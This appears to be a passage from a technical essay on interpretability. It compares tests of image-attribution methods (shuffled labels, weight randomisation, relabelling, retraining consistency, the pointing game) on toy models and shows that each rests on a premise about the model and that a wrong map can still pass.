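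### Asking for a change in a particular direction

Yang and Kim's relabelling test rejects the copy, mask and noise methods, which all have an average contrast of zero. The exact and swapped methods both score 0.5, the correct result when a model uses only one of the object's two pixels.

ReCo, from Fel and colleagues, also tests for both agreement and change. Here, the object model and the student are a pair that agrees, and the object model and the shuffled-label model are a pair that disagrees. The exact method's distances for these pairs are 0 and ⅔, so a threshold separates them perfectly. For the copy and the mask, both distances are 0, so no threshold can separate them. Noise might separate a single pair of distances by luck, but over many pairs the two sets of distances would overlap.

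Fel and colleagues' ImageNet results show a milder version of the same effect. Gradient times input scored higher than the plain gradient on MeGe, which measures only agreement (0.50 against 0.40), but slightly lower on ReCo (0.17 against 0.20).

### When the correct map misses the object

The shortcut model and the scene model compute the same function, so their exact maps are identical. But the shortcut model learned from object labels, so a localisation test counts the object as the right answer for it. The exact method therefore misses, while the copy and the mask hit. Across the object model and the shortcut model combined, the mask would score 100% and the exact method 50%, the same as noise.

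*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game to compare how well maps single out an object in a crowded picture. It included a control that always points at the centre. On one collection of photographs, the control hit the right object 69.5% of the time, more than LRP did on one of the paper's networks (68.1%). On a harder collection, the control scored 27.7% and LRP scored 32.5%. Crowded pictures therefore make it harder to succeed without using the model, but they don't stop a model from relying on the wrong thing.

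In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the map for "sink" highlights the tap instead. They count this as a failure and explain that sinks and taps often appear together. But if the network had learned to recognise sinks by their taps, the map was right and the test penalised it. When the map for "father" highlights a child, they instead treat the mismatch as information about the network, and suggest that it associates fathers with children. Neither map alone can show whether the network or the method caused the mismatch.

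The copy succeeds for a simpler reason. The object contains the brightest pixel, which also affects relevance mass. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* compares the share of attribution inside a tumour with the tumour's share of the picture, which is what a map with no information about location would score. In the example, the object covers half the picture, but the copy puts 4/7 (57%) of its attribution there, so it beats the baseline without using the model.

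Across 47 patients, the same paper found a correlation of 0.405 between the attribution inside the tumour and how well the network outlined it. This suggests that the maps become more diffuse when the network does worse. But a method that only copied the scan could show the same pattern if faint tumours are harder to outline. The paper also includes a weight-randomisation test, which would help to rule this out and which it describes as the minimum requirement for showing that a method measures the model.

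Measures that reward covering the whole object would score the mask above the exact method even on the object model, where the exact method highlights only one of the object's two pixels. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their own method on GoogleNet, an image network, and the better version depended on the measure. The contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game, against 79.3% for the ordinary version. When they used the maps to draw boxes around whole objects, the contrastive version had an error rate of 57.0%, against 38.7% for the ordinary version. The contrastive maps usually highlighted only the most distinctive part of an object.

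### The premises side by side

Each test relies on a premise about the models. A failure counts against the attribution method only if that premise is true.

| Test | Premise | What failure shows if the premise holds | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, Adebayo and colleagues | Training on shuffled labels changes what the correct map looks like | The map does not reflect what the network learned from the true labels | Whether either map is correct, since noise also passes |
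| Weight randomisation, Adebayo and colleagues | New weights change what the correct map looks like | The map does not reflect the weights that changed | Whether the map changed in the right way and by the right amount |
| Relabelling, Yang and Kim | One network needs the region more than the other does | The map does not reflect this difference | Which pixels matter within the region |
| Cross-model consistency, Ding and Koehn | Both models use the input in the same way | The map depends on something besides how the models use the input | Whether the map depends on the model at all |
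| Retraining, Fel and colleagues | Networks that are both right use the same features, and a network that is wrong uses different ones | The map does not separate the two cases | Whether the shared map is correct |
| Localisation, Zhang and colleagues | The model relies on the marked region | The map points away from what the model uses | Whether the map would be the same for any model |

Some premises are much easier to check than others. In the example, setting the object's two pixels to zero lowers the object model's output from 3 to 0 and leaves the scene model's output at 2. This confirms the premise of the relabelling test. The same check on the shortcut model leaves its output at 2, so an experimenter who ran it would have reason not to treat the object as the right answer in a localisation test.

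No check this simple is available for a real student or for a real network that has memorised shuffled labels.

Even when the premise holds, a map that fails the test may still be useful. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a map can ignore the weights and still depend on the network's architecture. Such a map could help someone study what the architecture contributes before training, though the fixed mask could not.

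### A wrong map that passes

The swapped method has the same result as the exact method in every column. It rearranges every map in the same way, and rearranging two maps identically doesn't change the correlation between them. It also keeps each score within its region, so the region averages and the pointing results stay the same. The two methods would therefore tie on any picture and any model, as long as the tests used only these measures.

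The swapped map is still wrong, because it attributes the object model's output to pixel 2, which has no effect on that output. Similarly, a map of a real image could highlight a dog's tail when the network recognises the dog by its head. Yang and Kim say that their framework makes no assumptions about the importance of individual features. That makes the premise easier to defend, but it also means the contrast score can't detect this kind of error.

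Using more regions doesn't help unless they divide the object. Rao and colleagues also ran their grid test with nine pictures instead of four, which lowers the score expected by chance from 0.25 to 0.11. The methods generally did worse on the larger grid, but every tile still contained a whole picture, so the test would miss a swap within a tile.

A relabelling test with finer regions would detect the swap. Suppose a second model outputs pixel 2, and the marked region is pixel 1 alone. The contrast between the object model and this second model is 1 for the exact method and −1 for the swapped one. With real photographs, the experimenter would need two networks known to rely on different parts of the same object, which is harder to arrange than one that relies on the object and one that relies on the scene.

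Removing single pixels would also expose the error. The object model's output falls from 3 to 0 without pixel 1 and stays at 3 without pixel 2. This test is conclusive for a linear model, but for a deep network it is open to Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to altered pictures.

How much the error matters depends on the question. For all five models, the swapped map would correctly show whether the model relies on the object or the scene, but it would be wrong about which part of the object the model uses.
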